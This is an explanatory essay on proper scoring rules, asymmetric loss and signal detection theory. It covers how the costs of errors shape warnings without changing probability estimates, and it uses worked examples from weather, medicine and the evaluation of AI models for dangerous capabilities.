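A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probability forecasts so that reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who reports 5% scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't occur and 0.9025 if it does.

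Let p be the forecaster's credence and q the probability they report. By their own lights, there is a chance p of scoring (1 − q)² and a chance 1 − p of scoring q². The expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves the same result by setting the derivative to zero. A forecaster with a credence of 5% who reports 34% worsens their expected score from about 0.05 to 0.13.

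Now suppose an agency decides that missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm and multiplies the penalty by w whenever the event happens. The expected score becomes:

wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Its derivative with respect to q is −2wp(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q. Setting this to zero gives the best report:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a credence of 5% and w = 10, the best report is 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. The agency wanted its forecasters to take catastrophes seriously, and it has instead paid them to exaggerate. The effect is large for small probabilities:

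| Credence | Best report if w = 10 | Best report if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

The formula multiplies the odds by w, so if w is 10, a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 10 to 19. A reader can recover the 5% by dividing the new odds by w, but only if they know w. The formula is a special case of a theorem by Gneiting about scores that weight some outcomes more than others.

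Judging forecasters only after disasters is worse, because false alarms then go unpenalised. This is like making w infinite, and the best report is 100% whatever the evidence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) observes that public evaluation often works this way, since people ask who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two studies in which researchers did the same, scoring weather models only when extreme weather occurred, which favours models that predict extremes too often.

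### Counting misses more without rewarding exaggeration

The agency is still right that some errors matter more than others. It can reflect this in the score by weighting the decisions people make with the forecast rather than the outcomes.

Suppose a user acts whenever the reported probability is above a threshold t, and loses 1 − t from a miss and t from a false alarm. At a threshold of 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the forecaster's true credence is p, then by the forecaster's estimate this user does best to act exactly when p is above t, and reporting p leads the user to do so. The same is true for users at every other threshold. A score that adds up all these users' losses therefore rewards the forecaster for reporting their true credence, however many users have each threshold.

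The ordinary Brier score is such a sum, apart from a factor of two, with the users' thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), which deals with medical risk predictions, replaces the even spread with one based on the decisions doctors face. An agency worried about catastrophe could likewise give most of the weight to thresholds below 10%. A forecaster who believed the risk was 5% would still do best by reporting 5%, and the agency could better identify forecasters who can tell a 1% risk from an 8% one.

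A scoring rule can penalize one kind of error much more than the other and still be proper. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives an example for earthquakes, in which higher scores are better. A forecaster who reports a probability of q receives 1 − q either way, plus the natural logarithm of q if there is an earthquake. Reporting 1% before an earthquake scores about −3.6, and reporting 99% before a quiet day scores 0.01. Although the miss is penalized far more, a forecaster who believes the probability is p still gets the highest expected score, p × log(q) + 1 − q, by reporting q = p. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2022), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, extend the idea from yes-or-no events to quantities such as employment growth, building on a method that Robert Winkler published in 1994.

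*Who has the best probabilities?* warns that an employer's bonus generally has to be proportional to the score, because a nonlinear reward can make dishonest reports profitable again. A proper score also guarantees only that the true distribution comes out best on average, not that the less harmful of two wrong forecasts will score better. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) compares a normal forecast with twice the correct variance and one with half of it. The vague forecast does better under the logarithmic score, and the overconfident one does better under another common proper score. Whoever chooses a score therefore still has to judge which mistakes matter, but the forecaster doesn't have to change a probability to reflect that judgement.

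### Working out a forecaster's costs from their errors

Forecasters seldom say how much worse they consider one kind of error than the other, so if their errors lean one way, they may have shaded their numbers sensibly or just been wrong. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tried to distinguish these explanations using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give point forecasts of US economic growth without being told whether to report a mean, a median or some other summary of their expectations. Of the 108 forecasters who had taken part for at least 20 quarters, 90 predicted too little growth on average.

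Elliott and colleagues assume that a forecaster's loss grows with the square of the error, with a weight α (between 0 and 1) on predictions that are too low and a weight 1 − α on those that are too high. If α is 0.5, the forecaster minds both equally. A forecaster who minimises expected loss will choose numbers so that, over time:

α × total of the under-predictions = (1 − α) × total of the over-predictions

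We can solve this for α. If someone's under-predictions add up to 18 percentage points and their over-predictions to 12, α is 12/30, or 0.4. That person behaves as if over-predicting were 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as bad as under-predicting.

But the calculation gives an α for any forecaster who has erred in both directions. An economist who had failed to notice that productivity was rising could produce the same 18 and 12, and would also get an α of 0.4. We therefore can't tell prudence from error by bias alone, because some set of costs would always justify the bias.

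Elliott and colleagues get the additional information they need by checking whether a single α fits the errors under different conditions. Steady caution would make over-predictions the same share of a forecaster's total error, say 40%, after strong quarters and weak ones. If the share is 20% after strong quarters and 70% after weak ones, no fixed α explains both, and the forecaster has probably neglected information in the previous quarter's figures. Their costs might also have changed, but the test assumes they didn't. The formal version uses several kinds of past information at once and rejects the assumption that the forecaster is rational if the implied values of α differ by more than chance would explain.

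When Elliott and colleagues assumed that both kinds of error were equally bad, close to 30% of the forecasters failed a test that only 5% would fail by chance. When they allowed one kind to be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to about 5%. Most values of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so fairly modest caution about over-predicting growth was enough to explain the bias. In a second survey that recorded where people worked, none of the six academics showed significant bias, but six of the fifteen bank forecasters did. This fits the idea that one kind of error is worse for bankers than the other, though the groups are very small.

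Prudence is a plausible explanation for the results, but they don't establish it. Elliott and colleagues warn that with so few forecasts per person, the test will often miss real irrationality. A forecaster's mistake can also cancel out deliberate shading, making the forecaster look unbiased. Some forecasters may also be trying to impress clients, so α may partly reflect how errors would hurt their reputation.

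The same caveat applies to *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions* (Guler, Ng and Xiao, 2014). They infer that the Federal Reserve treated over-predicting growth as about 1.5 times as bad as under-predicting it, and that a computer maker treated forecasting too little demand as about four times as bad as forecasting too much. The computer maker's ratio would be fairly easy to check against the cost of lost sales and unsold stock. Elliott and colleagues call for such data, which would show whether a forecaster's apparent caution matches the losses they actually face.

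We can't look for shading in forecasts of human extinction by analysing a series of past errors. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 34% therefore has to tell people whether they believe it is 34%, or believe it is 5% and raised the number because they give a missed catastrophe ten times the weight of a false alarm.

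## Why can people who agree on the odds disagree about raising the alarm?

Two people can see the same evidence, honestly report the same probability and still disagree about whether to raise the alarm, because one minds missing a real danger far more than the other does. Someone who hears only that one warned and the other kept quiet may conclude that the first is more pessimistic, or better at spotting danger. Researchers can tell these explanations apart using signal detection theory, which engineers and statisticians developed in the early 1950s to describe how a receiver picks out a signal from noise. Psychologists soon adopted it, and David Green and John Swets set it out in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

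### Evidence that overlaps

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In its illustration, healthy eyes give pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50. A reading below 10 means a healthy eye and a reading above 40 means glaucoma, but anything from 10 to 40 could come from either. Even a perfectly careful doctor will make mistakes in that range.

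The doctor has to choose a cut-off, called the *criterion*, at which to start diagnosing glaucoma, say a reading of 30. A diseased eye above the criterion is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A healthy eye above it is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. If the doctor lowers the criterion to 20, misses will decrease and false alarms will increase. Reducing both requires better evidence, so that the readings from healthy and diseased eyes overlap less.

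*Discrimination* is how well an observer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, however readily they warn. If the readings for dangerous cases and for harmless cases each follow a bell curve with the same spread, researchers measure discrimination by d′ ("d prime"), the number of standard deviations between the two averages. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the readings don't help the observer tell the cases apart.

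Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows how easily people confuse discrimination with the criterion. Two people study some faces and then try to pick them out from a mixture of old and new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. The first person seems to have the better memory because 84% of their answers are right, compared with 74% of the second person's.

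To check, we can convert each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, written z, and subtract:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This is 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first person and about 2 − 0 = 2 for the second. Their memories are equally good, and the second person is just readier to say yes.

A *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. These are some points on the curve for d′ = 2, with the criterion measured in standard deviations above the average harmless reading:

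| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| −0.16 | 98% | 56% |

The rows for 1 and 0 describe Wixted's two people. An observer moves along the curve by changing the criterion and to a higher curve by getting better evidence. The area under the curve therefore measures discrimination independently of the criterion. It equals the chance that an observer who sees one dangerous case and one harmless case can tell which is which. That chance is 50% for an observer who guesses and about 92% when d′ is 2.

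Swets and colleagues compare three early blood tests for HIV. One test caught 95% of infections and gave false alarms for 17% of uninfected samples. Another caught 92%, with false alarms for only 5%. The area under the curve was 0.97 for both, so they were about equally good at telling infected blood from uninfected, and their makers had chosen different criteria. The third test caught 79%, with false alarms for 12%, which is worse than the second test on both measures. Its area was 0.92, and changing its criterion would not have made it as good as the others.

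### Where to put the criterion

The best criterion depends on how common the danger is and on what each of the four outcomes is worth. Let p be the *prior*, the probability of danger before the observer sees the reading. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the reading is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the reading. The observer should raise the alarm when

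odds after the reading × (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss) > benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the likelihood ratio above which an alarm is worthwhile, usually written β:

β = (1 − p)/p × (benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

An observer should demand stronger evidence (a higher β) before raising the alarm when the danger is rare, but accept weaker evidence (a lower β) when missing it would do great harm. An airport baggage screener faces both conditions, because bombs are extremely rare and missing one is a disaster.

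Landy, in a chapter also called *Signal Detection Theory*, converts β into a position on the scale of readings. If harmless readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio at a reading of x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives:

criterion = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Suppose Anna and Ben review test results for AI models. They agree that 1% of the models are dangerous and that the test has a d′ of 2. A model scores 1.5. By the formula, the likelihood ratio is exp(3 − 2), or about 2.7, so this score is about 2.7 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds after the test are about 2.7 to 99. Anna and Ben both conclude that the probability of danger is about 2.7%.

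Suppose Ben and Anna consider only how bad each kind of error is. Ben considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so his β is 99. His criterion is therefore 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3, and he stays silent. Anna considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so her β is 99/1,000, or 0.099. She warns because her criterion is only 1 + ln(0.099)/2, or about −0.16.

Over 10,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, their results would look like this:

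| | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 100 | 10 | 98 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 9,900 | 5 | about 5,560 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 33% | 98% |

About 98% of Anna's flags are false alarms, but she isn't overestimating the danger. Her own estimates imply that only about 1.7% of the models she flags are dangerous, which matches what happens. By her weights, a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 1,000, so her errors add up to about 7,100. The total would be 9,900 if she flagged every model and about 90,000 if she used Ben's criterion. Ben has equally good reason to reject her criterion, because by his weights her errors add up to about 5,570 and his own to 95.

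They could also compare their decision thresholds. Ben warns when the probability is above 50%, and Anna when it is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The model's 2.7% lies between the two, so they should discuss whether a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That includes discussing whether people will stop heeding alarms that are nearly always false. If so, Anna has to include that harm when she judges how bad a false alarm is.

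### How people choose in practice

The makers of the HIV tests chose their criteria for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Swets and colleagues point out that throwing away a good pint of blood does much less harm than wrongly telling a person they are infected. Infection rates also ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone clinics. Even if the consequences of each error had stayed the same, that difference in rates should have moved the criterion, β, from around 3,000 to nearly 1.

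Inspectors of aircraft parts varied even more. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using electrical (eddy-current) displays. Swets and colleagues plot each technician's hit rate against their false-alarm rate, and the points cover almost the whole usable area of the graph. Some technicians flagged hardly any sound metal and others flagged nearly all of it. Bases also differed in how well their technicians could tell cracked metal from sound metal, with the average area under the curve ranging from about 0.55 at the worst bases, barely better than guessing, to 0.95 at the best. Telling every technician to be more careful would have been bad advice for those who already flagged nearly all the sound metal, and it wouldn't have helped technicians at the worst bases recognise cracks.

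In the University of Washington dissertation *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk*, Qin (2024) measured people's readiness to act separately from how likely they thought the danger was. In earlier weather experiments, participants had slightly overestimated the chance of severe weather, yet often failed to protect themselves when the expected loss justified it.

Qin began by reanalysing two online experiments about tornadoes, with 83 and 85 participants. On each of 68 trials, people saw a forecast such as "30% chance of tornado", rated how likely they thought a tornado was, and chose whether to take shelter. If a tornado struck, anyone who hadn't sheltered lost 1,000 points. Shelter cost 90 points in one experiment and 270 in the other, so it was worth taking when the chance of a tornado was above 9% or 27%, respectively. Participants earned real money for the points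 they kept.

Qin then estimated each person's threshold, the likelihood above which they took shelter. For someone who sheltered on half the trials, this was the value that half of their likelihood ratings exceeded. The method assumes that people shelter whenever their rating is above a fixed threshold. The average threshold was 31% when it should have been 9%, and 41% when it should have been 27%. Participants' likelihood ratings were also too high, averaging 34% in the first experiment, where tornadoes occurred on 23.5% of trials. People overestimated the danger but still sheltered too rarely, because their thresholds were much higher than the stakes justified.

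Three new experiments used droughts. Participants advised farmers whether to plant an ordinary crop or an expensive drought-resistant one, over 50 trials with forecasts from 20% to 80%. In the second experiment, Qin gave three groups (157 people in all) different costs for the resistant crop, so that it was worth planting above a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of drought:

| Best criterion | Estimated criterion | Average likelihood rating |
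|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 37% |
| 50% | 48% | 39% |
| 75% | 58% | 38% |

Changing the costs changed people's criteria but made no significant difference to how likely they thought a drought was. It didn't affect their discrimination either, with an area under the curve of 0.70 to 0.71 in every group. The participants seem to have kept their probability estimates separate from their criteria, much as they should under decision theory.

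But they adjusted their criteria too little and stayed too close to 50%. Qin suggests that people may start from the middle of the scale and not move far enough. *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (2019) reports a similar result for a visual task, where people shifted their criterion less than the odds and rewards called for.

The other two drought experiments tested whether people wait for a higher probability when the task describes the outcomes as losses instead of gains. In the experiment with 96 participants, the probability they waited for differed by 2.9 percentage points between the two wordings, which could have been due to chance. In the one with 558, the difference was 2.7 points and statistically significant. Again, the wording had no significant effect on likelihood ratings.

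People played these games for small bonuses, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real storms, let alone to AI. Qin's fixed criterion is also a simplification, since people may become more cautious after a recent disaster. But the assumption passed a reasonable check. If people act whenever their rating is above a criterion, the hits and false alarms from their choices should lie on the ROC curve calculated from their ratings, and they did in eight of the nine drought conditions.

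Qin's participants already overestimated the chance of a tornado, so an official who sees few people take shelter may be wrong to assume they think one is unlikely and make the forecast sound worse. Qin proposes giving people an accurate forecast along with the probability above which shelter is worthwhile, though nobody had yet tested the two together.

### Better tests and stricter pass marks

Before releasing an AI model, a developer might test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The score is a noisy measure, like an eye pressure reading. A harmless model may score high because the questions happened to match its training data, and a dangerous one may score low because the testers wrote poor prompts. The criterion is the highest score at which the developer still treats a model as safe.

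A regulator who thinks developers are missing too many dangerous models can require them to lower the score at which a model is flagged. This will catch more dangerous models but also hold back more harmless ones. On the ROC curve for d′ = 2, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises the hit rate from 50% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 16%. That may well be a good trade, but the test is no better at telling dangerous models from harmless ones, so a developer who calls it more accurate is mistaken.

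Better tests can reduce both kinds of error. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists read mammograms as usual, and later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With the false-alarm rate held at 20%, these aids raised the share of cancers the radiologists caught from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept catching 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. The choice of how to divide such a gain between the two errors again depends on values.

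For AI models, testers could use more tasks, write better prompts and have experts grade the answers. If one test has a d′ of 1, averaging four equally good tests with independent errors raises it to 2, and averaging sixteen raises it to 4. But if the same poor prompts lower a dangerous model's score on all sixteen, the average will also be too low.

Suppose Anna and Ben get better tests and each chooses the best criterion for them, with the same values as before:

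| d′ | Dangerous models Ben catches | Harmless models Ben flags | Dangerous models Anna catches | Harmless models Anna flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 98 | 5,560 |
| 3 | 49 | 12 | 99 | 2,310 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | over 99 | 770 |

With better evidence, they disagree less often, even if neither changes their mind about how bad a miss would be. They disagree on 56% of harmless models when d′ is 2, but on only 8% when it is 4. Improving the tests may therefore be an easier way to settle arguments about releasing a model than persuading people to share values. Until the tests improve, a company can still add safeguards when a result is ambiguous.

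To find out how good the tests are, someone has to try them on models whose abilities are already known. The Air Force had a similar problem, because it could reliably learn whether a specimen was cracked only by destroying it. An AI developer could train some models to have a dangerous ability, keep them secure, and see whether the tests detect it. The trial should also include harmless models, because a test that flags every model would flag all the dangerous ones too.

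### What one alarm leaves open

Wixted describes someone who says "yes" to all 25 faces they have studied. They may have an excellent memory, or they may remember nothing and say yes to everyone. The only way to tell is to show them some new faces as well. Similarly, an expert who raises the alarm about one AI model may have noticed something that others missed, or may warn about nearly every model. We can't tell which from one case, because it isn't enough to work out the expert's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

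Even a long record of someone's alarms doesn't show why they raised them so readily or so rarely. Landy explains that hit and false-alarm rates are enough to calculate d′ and the criterion, but not the prior and the costs that led to the criterion. Suppose Carl, like Ben, minds both errors equally, but believes that 91% of models are dangerous. His β is 9/91, or about 0.099, the same as Anna's, so he will raise exactly the same alarms, although she is cautious and he is pessimistic. We could tell them apart by asking each how likely the model that scored 1.5 is to be dangerous. Anna would say 2.7% and Carl would say 96%. If they also learned which models turned out to be dangerous, Carl would soon discover that his prior was far too high.

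We have no such record for human extinction to correct him with. We also learn less from a single p(doom) than from Anna's and Carl's answers, because we don't know the speaker's prior or how good their evidence is. To reach 20%, someone who started at 1% would need evidence about 25 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, while someone who started at 20% would need none. So if one researcher says 20% and another says 2%, the first may be better at recognising danger, have started from a higher prior, or be readier to give an alarming number when the evidence is ambiguous.

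Asking both researchers to forecast many smaller events, such as which models will pass a particular test by next year, would help to show which of them discriminates better. Skill at such questions might not extend to extinction, but it would be better evidence than the p(doom). To learn about their criteria, we would have to ask separately how high the risk must be before they would support a given precaution, and their answers might not match what they would do. In Qin's second experiment, people in the 25% group who said they had used a criterion put it at 44% on average, but their choices implied about 34%. Richardson's method of having people choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble would probably be more reliable.

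## Do people judge an outcome more likely because it is worse?

Anna counts a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, yet she gives the model the same 2.7% chance of being dangerous as Ben does. In several experiments, however, people who saw the same evidence gave a higher probability when the outcome was worse. Psychologists call this the *severity effect*. It is usually small and often fails to appear, and it is clearest when somebody could still act on the estimate.

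### Guessing high to be safe

The usual explanation is that people allow for asymmetric loss when they estimate, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gives the example of a patient whose doctor mentions a "slight chance" of skin cancer. If the doctor means 5%, a patient who takes it to mean 1% may skip check-ups and die of a treatable tumour, while a patient who takes it to mean 10% only has a few unnecessary check-ups, so it is safer to guess high. If the doctor mentions a slight chance of an upset stomach instead, neither mistake matters much.

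In 1990, Weber and Hilton asked people what probability "a slight chance" meant for stomach trouble and for skin cancer. Most gave a higher number for stomach trouble because it is much more common. But people who thought they were equally prone to both gave a higher number for skin cancer. The worst outcomes tend to be rare, so their low base rates can easily hide an effect of severity, and a good experiment has to separate the two.

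Weber suggests that people start from a best guess and then imagine other values it might take. Someone who dreads the outcome imagines more values above the guess than below it, which raises the final estimate. Price estimates seem to shift in the same way. Suppose a mechanic values an old Volvo at \$2,300 and an uncle who likes fixing cars values it at \$1,800. If you trust the mechanic more and weight the two values 70 to 30, you get \$2,150. A buyer, who loses by overestimating, might then shift a quarter of the \$500 gap towards the lower value and call the car worth \$2,025. A seller might shift it the other way and say \$2,275. Birnbaum and Stegner found in 1979 that people did shift their estimates in these directions when told whether they were acting for the buyer or the seller, even though the question was what the car was truly worth.

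Leaning high or low can make sense when estimating a single price. But if a patient raises their estimate of the probability of cancer because they dread it, and then combines that estimate with how bad cancer would be, they have counted the dread twice.

Weber's account, unlike simple fearfulness, predicts that severity should not affect how likely people judge an outcome to be if overestimating the likelihood is as harmful as underestimating it. If overestimating is more harmful, people should judge worse outcomes less likely.

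### Poisonous apples and falling bombs

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided the problem of base rates by showing people the probability as a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree. Yellow trees bore bad apples, and they filled under 5%, half or over 90% of the grid. There were too many cells to count, so participants estimated by eye the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking at random, would take an apple from a yellow tree. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and the other that they were only sour.

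The poison group gave higher estimates, although both groups saw identical grids. The effect appeared again in an exact repeat and in a third experiment with new colours and proportions. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, a doctoral thesis, reports these experiments in full and adds two that the article left out:

| Comparison | People analysed | Variation explained | Average difference |
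|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous or sour apples | 73 | 9% | 5 points |
| The same, repeated | 100 | 4% | 3 points |
| The same, new grids | 227 | 2% | 3 points |
| Bomb may hit a city or empty fields | 61 | 0.1% | not significant |
| The same, with a grid over the map | 110 | 0.4% | not significant |
| Farmer can or can't protect his daughter | 192 | 3% | 3 points |

The third column shows how much of the variation between people's average estimates the story explains (*partial eta squared*). The differences in percentage points are approximate and are calculated from the test statistics.

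A shift of three percentage points would be hard to notice at 50%, but it could matter a great deal for a rare disaster. Someone who believed the probability was 1% but reported 4% would quadruple the expected loss. The experiments can't show whether the shift would be that large for a very rare event, because even the sour-apple group estimated the smallest share of yellow trees at about 13%, when it was actually under 5%.

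In the bomber story, a plane short of fuel had to drop its bomb, which might land harmlessly in a river or explode on the land beside it. People used a map to estimate the chance of it hitting land, and their estimates didn't differ between a crowded city and empty fields. Harris first suspected the display, because people could count the trees in the orchard story but had nothing to count on the map. Laying a grid over the map changed nothing. The results seem to differ because the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas nobody's estimate could affect where the bomb fell.

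The last experiment in the table tested this directly. All participants read about poisonous apples. In one version, the farmer wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt the girl. In the other, he had tried everything and nothing would keep her out. Participants gave higher estimates when the farmer had a fence to decide about, except when nearly all the trees were poisonous. If fear alone raised the estimates, they should, if anything, have been higher in the second version, because people tend to feel more afraid when they are helpless.

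A further experiment, with 205 people, combined both changes. Participants estimated the chance that debris from air force training flights would land on a town or on wasteland, and the air force either could or couldn't still choose another site. Severity raised estimates only when the air force had a choice, as Harris had predicted. But the predicted and actual patterns matched only modestly (a correlation of 0.22), and the standard test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not significant. In the fence story, only the farmer who had a decision to make asked for the participant's help, so people may have believed the same thing in both versions but given a more cautious answer to someone who was going to use it.

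### How likely is "unlikely"?

Advisers often give a probability in words, which leaves listeners more room to adjust it. In a 2011 experiment, Harris and Corner described a rise in sea level as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and asked people what number the phrase meant. People gave a higher number if the rise would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island. Only the consequences of the rise differed, so a difference in base rates can't easily explain the result.

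Earlier results were less consistent. Harris re-examined Weber and Hilton's medical scenarios and found the effect reliably in only four, where the severe outcome involved deciding whether to have a flu jab with possible life-threatening side effects. Scenarios in which a doctor only predicted an illness gave mixed results. This pattern fits the apple experiments, though that explanation came after the fact.

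People may also interpret a word like "possible" as a high probability because they think the speaker is being polite. A doctor who says that a serious illness is "possible" may be softening bad news, and a patient who realises this will assume, correctly and without bias, that the doctor thinks it quite likely. Politeness is a less plausible explanation for how people interpret a public warning, where nobody's feelings are at stake in the same way.

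### Weather forecasters and the risk matrix

All of these experiments used members of the public. In 2024, British psychologists and partners from four Southeast Asian weather services published two studies of 363 people who work in forecasting or are training for it. The studies used the World Meteorological Organization's risk matrix, a grid with four columns for the severity of an impact and four rows for its likelihood, from "very low" to "high". Participants read about an impact of heavy rain or flooding and its likelihood, given as a range such as 10–30%, then clicked on the cell they would use for a warning.

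This is a demanding test of the severity effect because severity has its own column, so a forecaster can convey that a flood would be terrible without changing the likelihood row.

The first study had 150 participants, in Indonesia and the Philippines. Filipino forecasters chose higher likelihood rows for more severe impacts, and Indonesian forecasters didn't. The main study had 213 participants, in four countries, and compared each person's ten warnings about severe impacts with ten about minor impacts that had the same likelihoods. Overall, forecasters chose higher rows for the severe ones, but the countries differed:

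| Country | Significant effect | Forecasters who rated severe impacts likelier overall | Forecasters who endorsed doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | yes | 61% | 19% |
| Malaysia | no | 52% | 17% |
| Philippines | no | 47% | 19% |
| Vietnam | yes | 79% | 32% |

If a forecaster's choices varied at random, the severe total would be higher up to half the time. The Malaysian and Philippine figures are therefore about what chance would produce, while Vietnam's is well above that.

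The two studies have conflicting results for both of the countries they share, so they provide little evidence about national character. Malaysian and Filipino participants took the survey in English, which may have weakened the effect. In the Philippines, an administrative error also put the research questions into the email inviting people to the main study, so some participants may have known what the psychologists were looking for.

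The psychologists also compared the likelihood row and severity column each person chose, and found that the two rose together in every country in both studies. This is weaker evidence, because a forecaster who wanted to send a strong warning might have chosen higher levels of both. The team checked whether people were aiming for a particular warning colour (the matrix runs from green to red) and concluded that this was not the main reason. Experience with the matrix made no difference to the effect.

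A severe first forecast could also influence the next one. In some scenarios, the forecast impact was either minor or severe three days ahead, then "significant" the day before, with the same likelihood in both cases. Indonesian and Vietnamese forecasters chose a higher likelihood row if the earlier outlook had been severe. This may have been reasonable, since the earlier outlook could still hold some information. Issuing two warnings instead of one didn't strengthen the severity effect.

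The forecasters then read warnings that someone else had supposedly placed on the matrix and turned each likelihood row into a percentage. They gave higher percentages for severe impacts at every likelihood level in Indonesia and Vietnam, at the upper two levels in Malaysia, and at none in the Philippines. Severity can therefore raise the same estimate twice. For example, one forecaster might read 20–40%, think of a severe flood and pick "medium" instead of "low". A colleague who sees "medium" beside the severe flood might then convert it into a higher percentage than they would for a minor one. If anything, the colleague should lower the percentage to correct for the first forecaster's caution. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, call this rise in probability as people pass it along the "probability escalation effect".

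Few forecasters thought they should raise the likelihood because an impact was more severe. The psychologists showed them a warning of a minor impact with a low likelihood and asked how they would warn of a severe impact that was just as likely. They could raise only the severity, or the likelihood as well. Most forecasters in every country chose to raise only the severity, and 71% of those who explained their answer said they would never raise the likelihood in such a case. How often forecasters said they would raise the likelihood was almost unrelated to how much they had raised it (a correlation of 0.03). The answers give no sign that the effect was a deliberate policy, though the questions were not designed to measure self-knowledge in any depth.

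The psychologists warn against treating the effect as a sign of incompetence. They think calibrated forecasts would be best in an ideal world, because people who use warnings have different thresholds for acting, but that leaning towards the safer error can be reasonable when a forecaster is unsure of the probability. That defence works better for the warning's colour than for its likelihood row, because a forecaster who is unsure whether the chance is 20% or 40% can say so and use the severity column to show how bad the outcome would be. The account also allows for leaning the other way, since a red warning is expensive and disruptive, and a forecaster who dreads issuing one unnecessarily might understate the likelihood.

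### Belief, report or action

Evolution might have made people judge an outcome more likely because it is worse. According to *error management theory*, if one kind of error harmed our ancestors more than another, natural selection favoured minds that made the less harmful error more often. Jumping away from a stick wastes only a moment, whereas stepping on a snake can be fatal. This might mean that evolution made people overestimate the chance of snakes.

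McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that jumping away from a stick doesn't show that a person overestimated the chance it was a snake, because jumping is an action. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance of a snake has good reason to jump, even though the jump will nearly always be unnecessary. Jumping is justified above a 50% chance of a snake when the two errors are equally bad, but above only 25% when missing a snake is three times as bad as jumping needlessly, so even a mild difference between the errors can produce a lot of jumping.

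We can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone has become more cautious because they think the danger is more likely or because they mind it more. Anna and Carl, for example, raise the same alarms for different reasons. McKay and Efferson's model adds a third possibility, that the person has become more certain that they are in a situation where one error is worse than the other.

McKay and Efferson also ask why evolution would produce false beliefs. Some have suggested that people are better off hearing an approaching object as closer than it is, since being ready early is better than being ready late. But people would do better still to judge the arrival correctly and get ready early, as a government with an accurate forecast can plan for an early date. A biased belief is useful only if something prevents the accurate one, for instance if working it out would take the brain too much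 energy. That may be true of some dangers, but supporters of the theory have to show it.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes an experiment with 670 people in Zurich that tried to separate the two explanations. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. The state had a one-third chance of being red, and each person received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. A wrong guess cost some groups 6 Swiss francs in either state, while for other groups it cost 12 francs if the state was red and 6 if it was blue.

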